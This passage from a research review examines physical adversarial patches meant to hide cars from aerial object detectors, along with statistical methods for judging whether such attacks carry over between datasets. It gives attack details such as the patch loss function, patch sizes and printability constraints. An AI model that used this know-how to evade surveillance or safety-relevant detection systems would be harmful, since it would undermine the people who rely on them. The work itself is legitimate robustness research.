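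The team concludes that the real-world threat from adversarial examples "may be overstated", and adds that ordinary camouflage is easier to use. They acknowledge that they tried only one kind of attack, did not search systematically through its settings or the printing methods, and judged some results by eye. No detector had more than eight hours of training. Apart from resizing that one patch, they left out the random transformations that Lee and Kolter had included to help patches keep working when photographed. The trial shows that a ready-made attack can fail completely from the air, but it is much weaker evidence about patches fitted to the site.

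### Cars on a side street and in a car park

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested that better-prepared attacker. They chose two places, photographed them from above and trained patches on those photographs to hide the cars there. One was a side street seen from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up. The other was a car park with about 400 spaces, filmed by a drone at 60 metres. (Wang, Lau and colleagues appear to have used the same two scenes for their ARMOR defence, so its results do not come from new locations.)

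The detector was YOLOv3, trained on COCO and then on COWC, and the attackers had full access to it. They tried two designs:

- a roof patch of 1,189 by 841 millimetres
- three strips on the ground around the car, each 3,200 by 200 millimetres, which leave the car itself untouched

During training, the software resized each patch to roughly its real size in the scene, rotated it by up to 20 degrees, and varied its brightness, contrast and noise. It then adjusted the patch to reduce

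L = max(S) + 0.01 NPS + 2.5 TV,

where max(S) is the highest objectness score anywhere in the image. NPS, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. TV, total variation, is the same kind of smoothness penalty as in the VisDrone attacks. The team also tried adding artificial snow, rain, fog and autumn leaves during training, but this made the patches less effective at lowering objectness, even on test images with simulated weather.

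The researchers measured success by how far a car's objectness score fell. For the physical test, they printed the patches on coated paper, put them on or around three cars, and compared the average score in video with and without the patches. The table converts the published ratios into percentage falls and averages the results for printed patches over the cars and conditions.

| Scene and design | Random patch, digital | Trained patch, digital | Trained patch, printed |
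|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29% | 71% | 73% (66–80%) |
| Side street, strips | 22% | 81% | 41% (25–57%) |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 51% (25–79%) |

On the side street, the roof patch was no less effective printed than it was digitally. The strips lost half their effect when printed, and the roof patch in the car park lost about two fifths. The digital figures average the fall for every car in the test images, while the printed figures come from two or three cars, so small differences between the columns mean little.

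The car-park result is hard to interpret because the physical test had no printed control. In the digital test there, a random pattern lowered objectness by 51%, as much as the printed adversarial patches did on average. The printed patches were less effective than that on the grey and white cars, slightly so on one and much less on the other. Covering part of the roof might account for most of the effect on those two cars. On the side street, every printed roof patch had more than twice the effect of the digital random pattern, so the trained pattern probably contributed there.

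The detector can still find a car after its score drops. A 25% fall from 0.9 leaves 0.68, still above the usual threshold of 0.5, while a 73% fall leaves 0.24. Du and colleagues plot how often the detector still found each car at different thresholds, and the plots show the same large differences between cars.

### New digital tests, old physical ones

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (June 2026) set out to measure how much less effective a patch is in physical tests than in digital ones. They used YOLOv3 with the same two-stage training, loss and two scenes as the earlier trial. However, their physical results are not new. The table credits Du and colleagues, and the scores, camera heights, patch sizes and frame totals all match the earlier trial. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial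 Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, nevertheless count the paper as an independent study that agrees with the desert trial.

Woo and Lee add new digital tests on the side-street images, including a version with strips on only two sides of the car. Without a patch, the detector's mAP was 56.2.

| Design | Simulated weather in training | mAP under attack | Fall in objectness |
|---|---|---|---|
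| Roof | no | 6.0 | 72.6% |
| Roof | yes | 4.1 | 53.8% |
| Three strips | no | 7.5 | 85.5% |
| Three strips | yes | 4.9 | 79.4% |
| Two strips | no | 10.9 | 67.4% |
| Two strips | yes | 5.5 | 66.5% |

Their main finding is that the best design differs between on-screen and physical tests. The three strips lower objectness most on screen, by 85.5%, but by only 25% to 57% in the physical tests. The roof patch lowers it by 72.6% on screen and by 66% to 80% on the side street. The abstract gives only the side-street range for the printed roof patch and omits the two weaker results from the car park.

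Woo and Lee attribute the difference to how each design works. The strips disturb the detector's view of the car's surroundings, so a small error in their placement relative to the car, a change of viewpoint or something covering part of a strip can weaken them. The roof patch moves with the car and stays visible. This explanation is plausible, but neither team deliberately moved the strips to measure how much the effect dropped. *CBA* (2023) reports the opposite pattern, in which patches on the target only slightly affect aerial detectors in the physical world, while a patch filling the background around it works well.

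The reversal also depends on the measure. By mAP, the roof patch already beats the three strips on screen, with or without weather in training. The paper's conclusion that simulated weather doesn't help depends on the measure too. Training with weather makes objectness fall less for all three designs, but it also gives a lower mAP, and so a stronger attack, in every pair in the table. This may be because patches trained with weather cause more false or misplaced boxes.

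Penalising abrupt colour changes during training strongly affected how well the patches worked. Without the penalty, three strips trained with simulated weather lowered objectness by only 33%. They lowered it by about 80% when the penalty had a weight of 1 or 2.5, and by 47% at a weight of 40, which produced an almost uniform colour. Hartnett and colleagues used no such penalty, but their attack and detector were different enough that omitting it may not have weakened their attack as much.

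### Decals on model vehicles

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera separately tested printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. A small model photographed from close by can take up as many pixels as a real vehicle seen from a drone, because an object of length L at distance d appears fL/d pixels long, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, and 21 pairs matched heights covered by their simulation.

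The detector, RetinaNet, found the vehicle in all 21 of the undecorated photographs and never lost it when the decal was on. With no successes in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or 13.3% for 21 attempts. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the trial can't show that anything was lost in printing. The limit is probably too low as well, since the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. Treating each pose as one attempt would raise it to 35%. The only success came in a pair excluded because it was taken from too close, equivalent to a height below the simulated range.

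In the simulation, decals optimised for the attack made the four detectors miss 2.9% to 6.8% of the vehicles they had otherwise detected, but unoptimised decals of the same size made them miss 1.1% to 4.9%. Depending on the detector, the unoptimised decals therefore accounted for between a third and nine tenths of the attack's apparent success.

They also printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure how much colour is lost in printing, and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than those requested. Restricting the optimiser to printable colours clearly weakened the attack on two of the four detectors, by one to two percentage points, which is a sizeable share of the already low rates.

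*CBA* and *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* both report better results, describing successful physical attacks in "proportionally scaled" experiments, which use scaled-down scenes. These tests reproduce an object's size in the image, but not the haze, full-size materials or camera movement of a real flight.

### Why the trials disagree

| | Desert Jeep | Side street and car park | Model vehicles |
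|---|---|---|---|
| Camera height | mostly 122 m | 40 m and 60 m | equivalent to 21–49 m |
| Patch | 1.2 m square on the Jeep, others on the ground | 1.19 × 0.84 m roof patch or ground strips | decal printed to scale |
| Images used to make the patch | xView, COWC or OATML | photographs of the same site | simulated city |
| Detector | four versions of Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet |
| Preparation for printing | valid colour values only | printable colours, smoothness, varied lighting | measured printer colours, simulated printing |
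| Success | false boxes on the patch or nearby objects missed | lower objectness score | detected vehicle lost |
| Result | no successful frame | scores 25–80% lower | 0 of 21 |

Height may explain the difference, since the desert drone flew two to three times as high as the other team's cameras. In the drone collection EVD4UAV, patches that shrank to under about 30 pixels had almost no effect. But the roof patches that worked may have been just as small. Each pixel in COWC covers 15 centimetres, so a patch 1.19 metres long would be about 8 pixels long. Du and colleagues do not report how large the cars were in the detector's input, but they chose scenes that resembled COWC.

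If those patches really were that small, their size in pixels matters less than whether the attacker designed them for that size. The software that made the successful roof patches had already resized them to about their true size in the scene. The desert patches were made to fill 160 or 320 pixels but then appeared many times smaller. The small patches in EVD4UAV were also shrunken copies of larger ones.

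Knowing the site also helps the attacker. Du and colleagues needed each patch to work in one street or one car park, whereas the desert patches had to carry over from satellite, aircraft or drone collections to a place that was not used to make the patch or train the detector. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera also found that a narrower task made attacks more successful, although their model labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Printable patches each made for a single image succeeded on all 24 images they tried, while one printable patch made for every vehicle and viewpoint succeeded on 42% of them.

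The detectors also differed in how well they worked without an attack. YOLOv3 gave the cars in its two scenes high scores to begin with, so any drop was easy to measure. In the desert, detectors classified the Jeep as a truck or, at close range, as a building. Bright sun, glare and dust clouds made detection harder and changed the patch's colours.

The effect of lighting is hard to isolate. On the side street, the roof patch lowered the white car's score by 80% in shade and 72% in sun, but it lowered the grey car's score by almost the same percentage in both. In the car park, the patch in shade was by far the most effective, but it was also the only one on the blue car, whose score was lower before the attack.

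Part of the disagreement comes from how each team defined success. The desert team looked for frames in which boxes appeared or disappeared. If a patch had lowered the Jeep's score from 0.95 to 0.70, they would have seen no change, while the other team would have recorded a fall of 26%. By the desert team's standard, the attack on the white car in the car park would probably have counted as a failure. But the difference in definitions can't explain the side-street results, where scores fell low enough for cars to disappear.

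### The same loss at ground level

Lee and Kolter tested their attack on COCO photographs and with a webcam. In the digital test, a patch 80 to 120 pixels wide, placed at random positions in a 416-pixel image, lowered YOLOv3's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 55.4 to 13.8. Printed on ordinary paper and held in front of the webcam, the patch hid several objects from the detector, including moving ones. It was less effective against objects farther away, and it had to be larger to hide objects when it was off to the side.

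The paper shows the physical result only through examples and gives no success rate, so one cannot calculate how much effectiveness the attack lost. The same attack worked when printed in another trial, where the patch filled much of the view and had been trained with random changes in rotation, scale and brightness. The patch in the desert trial was small and had been trained with almost none of these changes, so the difference between the two results can't be attributed to height alone.

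*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) provides figures for comparison from ground level. The team printed 60 patches on card, and 20 volunteers photographed them with phones in public places, producing 1,011 images. The patches are meant to make a detector report an object that is not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. The table shows how often patches made with a given detector fooled that same detector, counting first only reports with the intended label and then reports with any label.

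| Detector | Intended label, digital | Intended label, printed | Any label, digital | Any label, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Part of this loss is due to size, since the printed patches typically covered about 2% of the photograph and the digital ones were larger. Among patches covering less than 10% of the image, Faster R-CNN reported the intended object more often for printed patches (15%) than for digital ones (7%). The share of patches given any label still fell by about half, from 80% for digital patches to 41% for printed ones. Some of these detections may have had little to do with the attack, since detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, and the team printed no plain cards to test for this.

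Patches photographed from the air do not seem to lose consistently more of their effect when printed than patches photographed from the ground. At ground level, the rate for any label fell by 52% to 71% in relative terms between screen and print. In the trial by Du and colleagues, the fall in objectness shrank by about half for the strips and by 42% for the roof patch in the car park, but it did not shrink for the roof patch on the side street. In the desert, the effect disappeared entirely. The aerial results vary by more than any gap between air and ground.

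The comparison is rough, because making a detector report a false apple is a different task from hiding a car. The volunteers also photographed patches wherever they liked, while the patches on the side street had been made for that street. Measuring the effect of height would require filming the same cars and printed patches, along with plain printed patches of the same size, from the ground and from the air, using a detector that works well on both kinds of footage.

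### Whole-image noise

None of these trials tests whole-image noise such as TOG's. An attacker cannot print such noise on a car and has to add it to the image after the camera has taken it, so the printer, the sunlight and the distance to the car cannot weaken it. The failure in the desert is therefore no reason to expect EvoAttack, which changes scattered pixels in a finished image, to fail on drone photographs.

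An attacker who uses noise instead of a patch needs access to the images themselves. Hartnett and colleagues argue that someone who had broken into the computer network running a detector could usually do far more damage by other means. They mention a more realistic case, in which one service collects the images, another analyses them, and the attacker alters them between the two. To test that attack, researchers would need to add noise to aerial footage and then apply the compression, resizing and tiling that the images undergo before they reach the detector.

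## What it takes to claim that an attack does not depend on the dataset

The claim that an attack does not depend on the dataset could mean any of four things. The table lists them in order of how much evidence they need.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Works elsewhere: the attack can succeed on more than one dataset | Successes on each dataset, where random noise of the same size fails | Repeated failure on a new dataset |
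| Equal success: it succeeds about as often on each | Success rates with intervals, and a margin chosen in advance | Rates that reliably differ by more than the margin |
| Equal cost: it needs about as large a perturbation on each | Normalised perturbation sizes, with failed attacks included | A reliable difference in cost beyond the margin |
| Stable rank: it beats, and loses to, the same rival attacks on each | The same rivals, run with the same budget on every dataset | A reliable change in the order |

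Claiming that an attack keeps its rank across datasets takes the most evidence because it requires running other attacks for comparison, but it doesn't imply the other claims. For example, an attack could be the best available on both street scenes and drone images but hide 90% of cars in one and 20% in the other.

When some attacks fail, averaging over only the successes can misrepresent whether two datasets are equally hard to attack. Suppose an attack succeeds on all of 100 street scenes by changing 4% of the pixels inside the boxes on average, but on only the 60 easiest of 100 drone images, by changing 3%. The drone images look easier to attack because the average leaves out the 40 hardest. Plotting the success rate against the perturbation budget, here the share of pixels the attack may change, avoids this because a failed attack counts as a failure at every budget tested.

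### Why one counterexample is enough

Taken literally, "does not depend on the dataset" covers every dataset. For equal success, it means that

|s(A) − s(B)| ≤ Δ for every pair of datasets A and B,

where s is the success rate and Δ the largest difference that one is willing to ignore. Ten pairs that satisfy this make the claim more plausible without proving it, while a single pair that violates it proves the claim false.

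Choi and Tian's results provide such a pair for their one-step objectness attack, which removed 34% of the mAP on KITTI and 19% on COCO traffic. They tested it on thousands of images, so by that measure the attack isn't dataset-independent at any margin below 15 points. This holds whether the photographs or the retrained detector caused the gap. The result doesn't extend to EvoAttack, which would need its own counterexample.

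A counterexample to the claim that an attack does not depend on the dataset must be reliable. TM-EVO's slower run time on five KITTI images is too uncertain to refute such a claim. Authors can also make a claim harder to refute by narrowing it. Total failure on VisDrone would not contradict the claim that an attack "succeeds on cars in COCO and Waymo images, against RetinaNet".

### Separating the images from the detector

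Most re-runs train one detector on each dataset and attack it on images from the same dataset. Let s_ij be the success rate against a detector trained on dataset i, using images from dataset j:

s_ij = μ + D_i + I_j + (DI)_ij.

Here μ is the overall average, D_i the effect of the detector's training, I_j the effect of the images, and (DI)_ij any extra effect of that particular pairing. The usual re-run measures only s₁₁ and s₂₂. Their difference combines all three effects, and more images can't separate them.

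Suppose an attack hides 90% of cars from a street detector in street scenes and 60% from an aerial detector in drone images. Testing each detector on the other's images can show whether the detectors or the images explain the gap. If the attack still hides 90% from the street detector and 60% from the aerial detector, the detectors explain it. If the two figures swap, the images explain it. This test is hard to run when a detector barely works on unfamiliar images, as happened with the COCO-trained detector in the desert trial. A more practical test is to train another detector on both sets of images and attack it on each.

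*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the detector can matter when the images stay the same. Vanishing noise from TOG lowered the mAP of one implementation of YOLOv3 from 78.7 to 17.2, but lowered that of another only from 75.8 to 66.9.

In the other example, Winter and colleagues further trained a COCO-trained YOLOv3 detector on ordinary VOC photographs. Its clean mAP on VOC stayed at 75.8, but its mAP under a weak version of the mislabelling attack EBAD rose from 22.0 to 48.7. They attribute the improvement to a closer match between training and test images. However, the noise had probably been made for the original detector, so the change in weights may alone explain the improvement. Either way, two detectors with equal clean accuracy may not be equally easy to attack.

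### What else to hold fixed

A sound comparison uses the same detector designs and pretraining for every dataset, preferably with several training runs each, because results can vary even between runs on identical data. Accuracy on unattacked images should be similar across datasets. Where it isn't, researchers can count only the objects the detector found before the attack, and compare objects that had similar confidence scores.

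Attack settings should be chosen before anyone sees test results on the new data. Chan and Cheng chose the timing of EvoAttack's pixel schedule on COCO, so running it unchanged on drone images would test whether those settings carry over. Tuning it afresh on each dataset, with the same number of trial runs and on images kept out of the test, would instead test whether the tuning procedure carries over, which is a weaker but still useful claim. Comparing results after tuning on only one dataset would favour that dataset.

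The perturbation budget should be the same across datasets after normalisation, at the detector's input. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, an attack that resizes each image before adding noise. AFOG cut DETR's mAP to 13.2 on the resized images, but the mAP was 66.6 when they returned the attacked images to their original size. Two datasets with different image sizes could produce a similar gap even if their photographs showed the same things.

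Every dataset also needs its own control, either random noise of the same size or a plain patch, since detectors may miss small objects under any disturbance. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) includes such a control in its benchmark of 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors. It uses a driving simulator to produce a clean set of images, a set with random noise and a set for each attack, all with the same scenes, lighting and camera positions. Researchers can also set the camera's distance and angle in the simulator, so they could film the same car from the street and from above while changing nothing else. The results would still need checking on real photographs.

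Finally, the results need to be split by object size. An attack might hide 90% of small objects and 60% of large ones in every dataset. If 20% of the objects in the street scenes are small, its overall rate there is 66%. If 80% of the objects in the drone images are small, its overall rate there is 84%. The 18-point gap comes entirely from the mix of object sizes, not from the viewpoint or background, although for an attacker choosing targets, the attack does work better on the drone images.

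### What thirty successes in thirty images show

If an attack succeeds on all n randomly chosen images, the exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from

0.025^(1/n) to 1.

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 30 of 30 | 88% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |
| 300 of 300 | 99% to 100% |

The lower limit of about 90% given earlier for 30 images comes from a one-sided interval, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at the lower end. An attack that fails on one image in 20 would still have a 21% chance of succeeding on 30 in a row. So if an attack succeeds on all 30 images from COCO and all 30 from Waymo, that is good evidence that it works on both datasets, but it could still fail somewhat more often on one than on the other.

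Repeated runs on one image are not new images. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues had 50 successful TM-EVO runs on KITTI, but from only five images. With 50 different images, the lower limit would be 93%. With five, it is 48%. The general formula for n images with k runs each is

effective sample size = nk ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between runs on the same image. With a correlation of 0.8, the 50 runs are worth about six independent images.

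*Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) similarly distinguishes re-running an experiment with new random values, which tests whether the original result was a fluke, from changing the experimental setup, which tests whether the conclusion extends further. Repeating a genetic algorithm on the same photographs tests only whether the original result was a fluke.

The formula also applies to objects in the same image, so counting 50 cars in one drone photograph as 50 independent trials makes the interval too narrow. One remedy is to resample whole images, with all their objects, when estimating the uncertainty.

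### Showing that two success rates are equal

To support a claim that an attack succeeds equally often across datasets, researchers need an equivalence test. They start from the assumption that the success rates differ by at least a chosen margin Δ, then check whether the data rule that out. Finding no statistically significant difference is often mistaken for evidence that the rates are the same, but a small study can easily miss a large difference.

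In the usual version, one calculates a 90% interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies between −Δ and +Δ. For large samples, the interval is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.645 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the observed success rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of images. It uses 90% because the test checks each side of the margin separately, at the 5% level. The table applies a margin of 10 percentage points to three invented results.

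| Images per dataset | Success rates | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% and 80% | −5 to 25 points | no | not shown |
| 300 | 90% and 88% | −2 to 6 points | no | yes |
| 10,000 | 90% and 88% | 1.3 to 2.7 points | yes | yes |

With 30 images, the data are compatible with both equal rates and a gap of 25 percentage points. With 10,000 images, the rates differ, but by less than the margin. The approximate formula gives an interval of zero width when every attack succeeds, so small studies with this result need an exact method.

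If an attack's true success rate is 90% on both datasets, researchers need about 155 images from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the two rates differ by less than 10 percentage points. With a margin of 5 points, they need about 620 from each. They have to choose and justify the margin before seeing the results, because success rates on almost any two datasets would count as equivalent with a margin of 40 points.

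A ratio is a more natural margin for claiming that an attack needs the same amount of noise on two datasets. One might require the average normalised noise on one dataset to be between 0.8 and 1.25 times that on the other. EvoAttack needed nearly twice as much noise against Faster R-CNN as against RetinaNet, a difference that would be far outside that range.

### Two datasets are a sample of two

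Testing an attack on more images from one dataset gives a better estimate of its effect on that dataset, but doesn't show what would happen on a new one. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, stresses that the sample size for testing whether one algorithm generally beats another is the number of datasets, not the number of images in them.

That makes the usual samples very small. If an attack works on two out of two datasets, treated as a random sample of all datasets, the 95% confidence interval for the share of datasets on which it works starts at 16%. If it works on three out of three, the interval starts at 29%.

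Rankings have the same problem. If two attacks were equally good, the chance that one would win on all N datasets is 2 × 0.5^N, which is 50% for two datasets, 25% for three and 6.25% for five. The chance first falls below 5% at six datasets. In Demšar's table of critical values, five wins out of five count as significant at the 5% level, which is slightly too lenient for a two-sided test. For comparing two algorithms, he recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which also uses the relative size of the differences. For more than two, he recommends the Friedman test, which ranks all the algorithms on each dataset and compares their average ranks.

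Neither test would establish that an attack's rank is stable across datasets. If the sample contains mostly street scenes, an attack can have the best average rank and still lose on every aerial dataset. The results also have to show how the attacks rank on each dataset. Demšar also warns against averaging raw scores over datasets that aren't comparable, because an excellent result on one can make up for a failure on another.

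Datasets are not random samples, either. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Given only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

They then trained car detectors on six collections and tested each one on all six. Average precision was 72.4% on a detector's own collection and 44.8% on the others. The loss ranged from 4% for the detector trained on PASCAL VOC to 78% for the one trained on Caltech-101, a collection of mostly single objects. These detectors predate deep learning, so the loss may differ for current ones. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* returned to the subject with modern neural networks and noted in 2024 that these networks are also better at discovering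 bias in the data.

Torralba and Efros suggest several causes, including which scenes people collect, how they photograph objects, how they label them, and what appears in the background. When they added backgrounds from the other datasets to the test, performance fell by about 20% on three of the six datasets, although the objects to find were the same. A detector trained on street scenes has rarely had to distinguish a car from a rooftop air conditioner, and an attack might exploit that.

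*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that several datasets may overlap or share the same biases. COCO, VOC 2007 and VOC 2012, for example, all contain general photographs, so testing an attack on all three covers only one kind of image. To test whether an attack carries over between street scenes and aerial images, two driving datasets and two drone datasets would be more informative than four driving datasets, because they would show whether results differ more between the two kinds of image than within each kind.

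How many datasets would be enough? Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, offer a way to estimate this. They imagine running a study twice, each time on n new datasets, and calculate the probability that the two sets of results are similar:

E_n = P(MMD(X, X′) ≤ ε).

X and X′ are the two sets of results, MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures the distance between them, and ε is the tolerance. The researcher decides what counts as similar, for example whether the same method ranks first or whether the whole ranking agrees. The typical distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of datasets, so halving the tolerance requires about four times as many datasets.

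They applied this to a comparison of 32 ways of preparing data for a classifier. In a typical setup, it took about 15 datasets for a 95% chance that a repeat would agree closely enough on the best method. In one setup of a simulated study that added datasets ten at a time, the estimated number needed for agreement on the whole ranking settled at 12 or 13. Attacks on detectors might need more or fewer datasets. Matteucci and Neumann also caution that the estimate extends to new datasets only if the ones tested are representative.

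Even a perfectly repeatable study may not show that an attack is independent of the dataset. If an attack reliably wins on 70% of datasets and loses on 30%, large studies will keep reproducing that result, but the attack's rank still depends on the dataset. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) comes closer to what is required, with a statistical framework for showing that a finding is consistent across datasets from different domains or languages.

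### A common benchmark, but only for ground-level photographs

Winter and colleagues argue that published attacks on detectors are almost impossible to compare, because the papers use different datasets, measures of success and noise limits. Even the meaning of ε varies, since it limits the total change to any value in EBAD but only the change at each step in an attack called CAA. Another attack, OSFD, sets ε to 5 but produces changes of up to 7.

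None of the 12 papers in their table of recent attacks used more than four datasets, and only one, on an attack called LGP, combined ground-level photographs (COCO) with aerial ones (DOTA).

For their own benchmark, they propose measuring location and classification errors separately, alongside mAP:

- AP_loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a wrong label doesn't lower it.
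- The classification success ratio (CSR) is the number of objects found with the right label, divided by the number of labelled objects.

They describe CSR as independent of location errors, but it also falls when the detector misses an object entirely, because its denominator includes every labelled object. Dividing by only the objects that the detector still locates would isolate the classification errors.

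They recommend measuring the size of the noise with LPIPS, which compares a neural network's representations of the clean and attacked images and matches human judgement better than the usual norms. OSFD has the smallest maximum change of the attacks they tested, at 7 out of 255, but its LPIPS score is 0.19, higher than the 0.11 for a version of EBAD limited to a maximum change of 10. LPIPS measures visibility over the whole image, so a comparison with drone images would still need a measure of how much of each small object the noise changes.

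The main benchmark uses only detectors trained on COCO and test images from VOC 2007. It includes no aerial images, patches or dedicated vanishing attacks. Using the same images throughout makes the attacks comparable, but it can't show whether they would rank the same way on other datasets. Winter and colleagues list transfer across datasets as an open question. *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, which presents an earlier framework for patches, also used only PASCAL VOC.

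One of their main conclusions is that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. Their results support this for DINO, a recent transformer model, but not for transformers in general. The table gives the relative fall in mAP for detectors that were not used to make the noise.

| Detector | Transformer parts | Clean mAP | EBAD, made for YOLOv3 | OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | OSFD, made on Mask R-CNN |
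|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | none | 78.9 | 39.0% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| DETR | detection stage | 80.3 | 53.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | backbone | 86.9 | 17.1% | 85.5% | (source) |
| YOLOX | none | 87.5 | 12.1% | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| DINO | both | 89.6 | 4.5% | 27.3% | 40.2% |

DETR, also a transformer, lost about 90% of its mAP to OSFD and was more vulnerable to EBAD than FCOS, which has no transformer parts. YOLOX also has no transformer parts, but it resisted EBAD better than DETR and Mask R-CNN did. Resistance to EBAD correlates more closely with clean accuracy than with the use of transformers, although five detectors are too few to establish the cause. The paper's text gives DINO's largest loss as 27.3%, but the results include a loss of 40.2%, caused by noise generated on a Mask R-CNN whose backbone is from the same family as DINO's.

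Attacks designed for transformers can succeed even where transfer is poor. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025), which introduced AFOG, reports effective attacks on 12 detection transformers, all on COCO. More important for comparing datasets, the same noise on the same photographs lowered one detector's mAP by 93% and another's by 27%. A study that attacked FCOS on COCO and DINO on VisDrone could find a gap of that size even if the images made no difference.

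### The reply that a testing tool needs less

Chan and Cheng could fairly object that this standard is too high for their purpose. They present EvoAttack as a tool for testing detectors before deployment, and they use "agnostic" to mean that the method needs no model-specific or dataset-specific information. In the abstract of *Evoattack*, they say that the attack can generate images that existing models fail to process correctly. If a tester runs it on drone footage and the detector stops detecting the cars, the tester has found a real failure, regardless of how often the attack works on COCO.

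This is a good defence of the claim that the attack works elsewhere, and for a tool that finds failures, that may be all a user needs. It becomes inadequate when the tool finds nothing. Suppose a small perturbation exists that would fool the detector on each of n images, and the tool has a chance s of finding one on any given image. The probability that it finds none at all is

(1 − s)ⁿ.

If an attack tool has a 50% chance of success on each image against a vulnerable detector, and the images are independent, the chance that it fails on all ten images is about one in a thousand. If its success rate is 10%, that chance is 35%. A tester who knows the tool's success rate only on street scenes therefore can't tell whether finding no attacks on drone images means that the detector is robust or that the search works badly on small objects.

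The defence also fails when someone uses the tool to rank detectors or call one more robust than another, as Chan and Cheng do with RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. Extending such a ranking to aerial images requires evidence that the order is the same there. "Applicable without redesign to COCO, Waymo and aerial images" would describe what needs to be shown for a testing tool, without suggesting that its success rate or the effort it requires stays the same.

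### A reporting checklist

A paper that claims an attack does not depend on the dataset should report:

- which claim it makes (works elsewhere, equal success, equal cost or stable rank) and for which kinds of image
- whether the authors re-ran the attack or reused a finished perturbation
- each detector's design, training data and clean accuracy, including at least one detector tested on every kind of image
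- which settings the authors tuned, on which images, and when they fixed them
- the normalised budget at the detector's input, and the cost of failed attacks as well as successful ones
- the result for random noise or a plain patch on each dataset
- success by object and by image, split by object size in pixels
- the number of separate images, with repeated runs counted separately
- an interval for each rate and, for any claim of equality, the margin and the reason for choosing it
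- results for every dataset tried, including those where the attack failed
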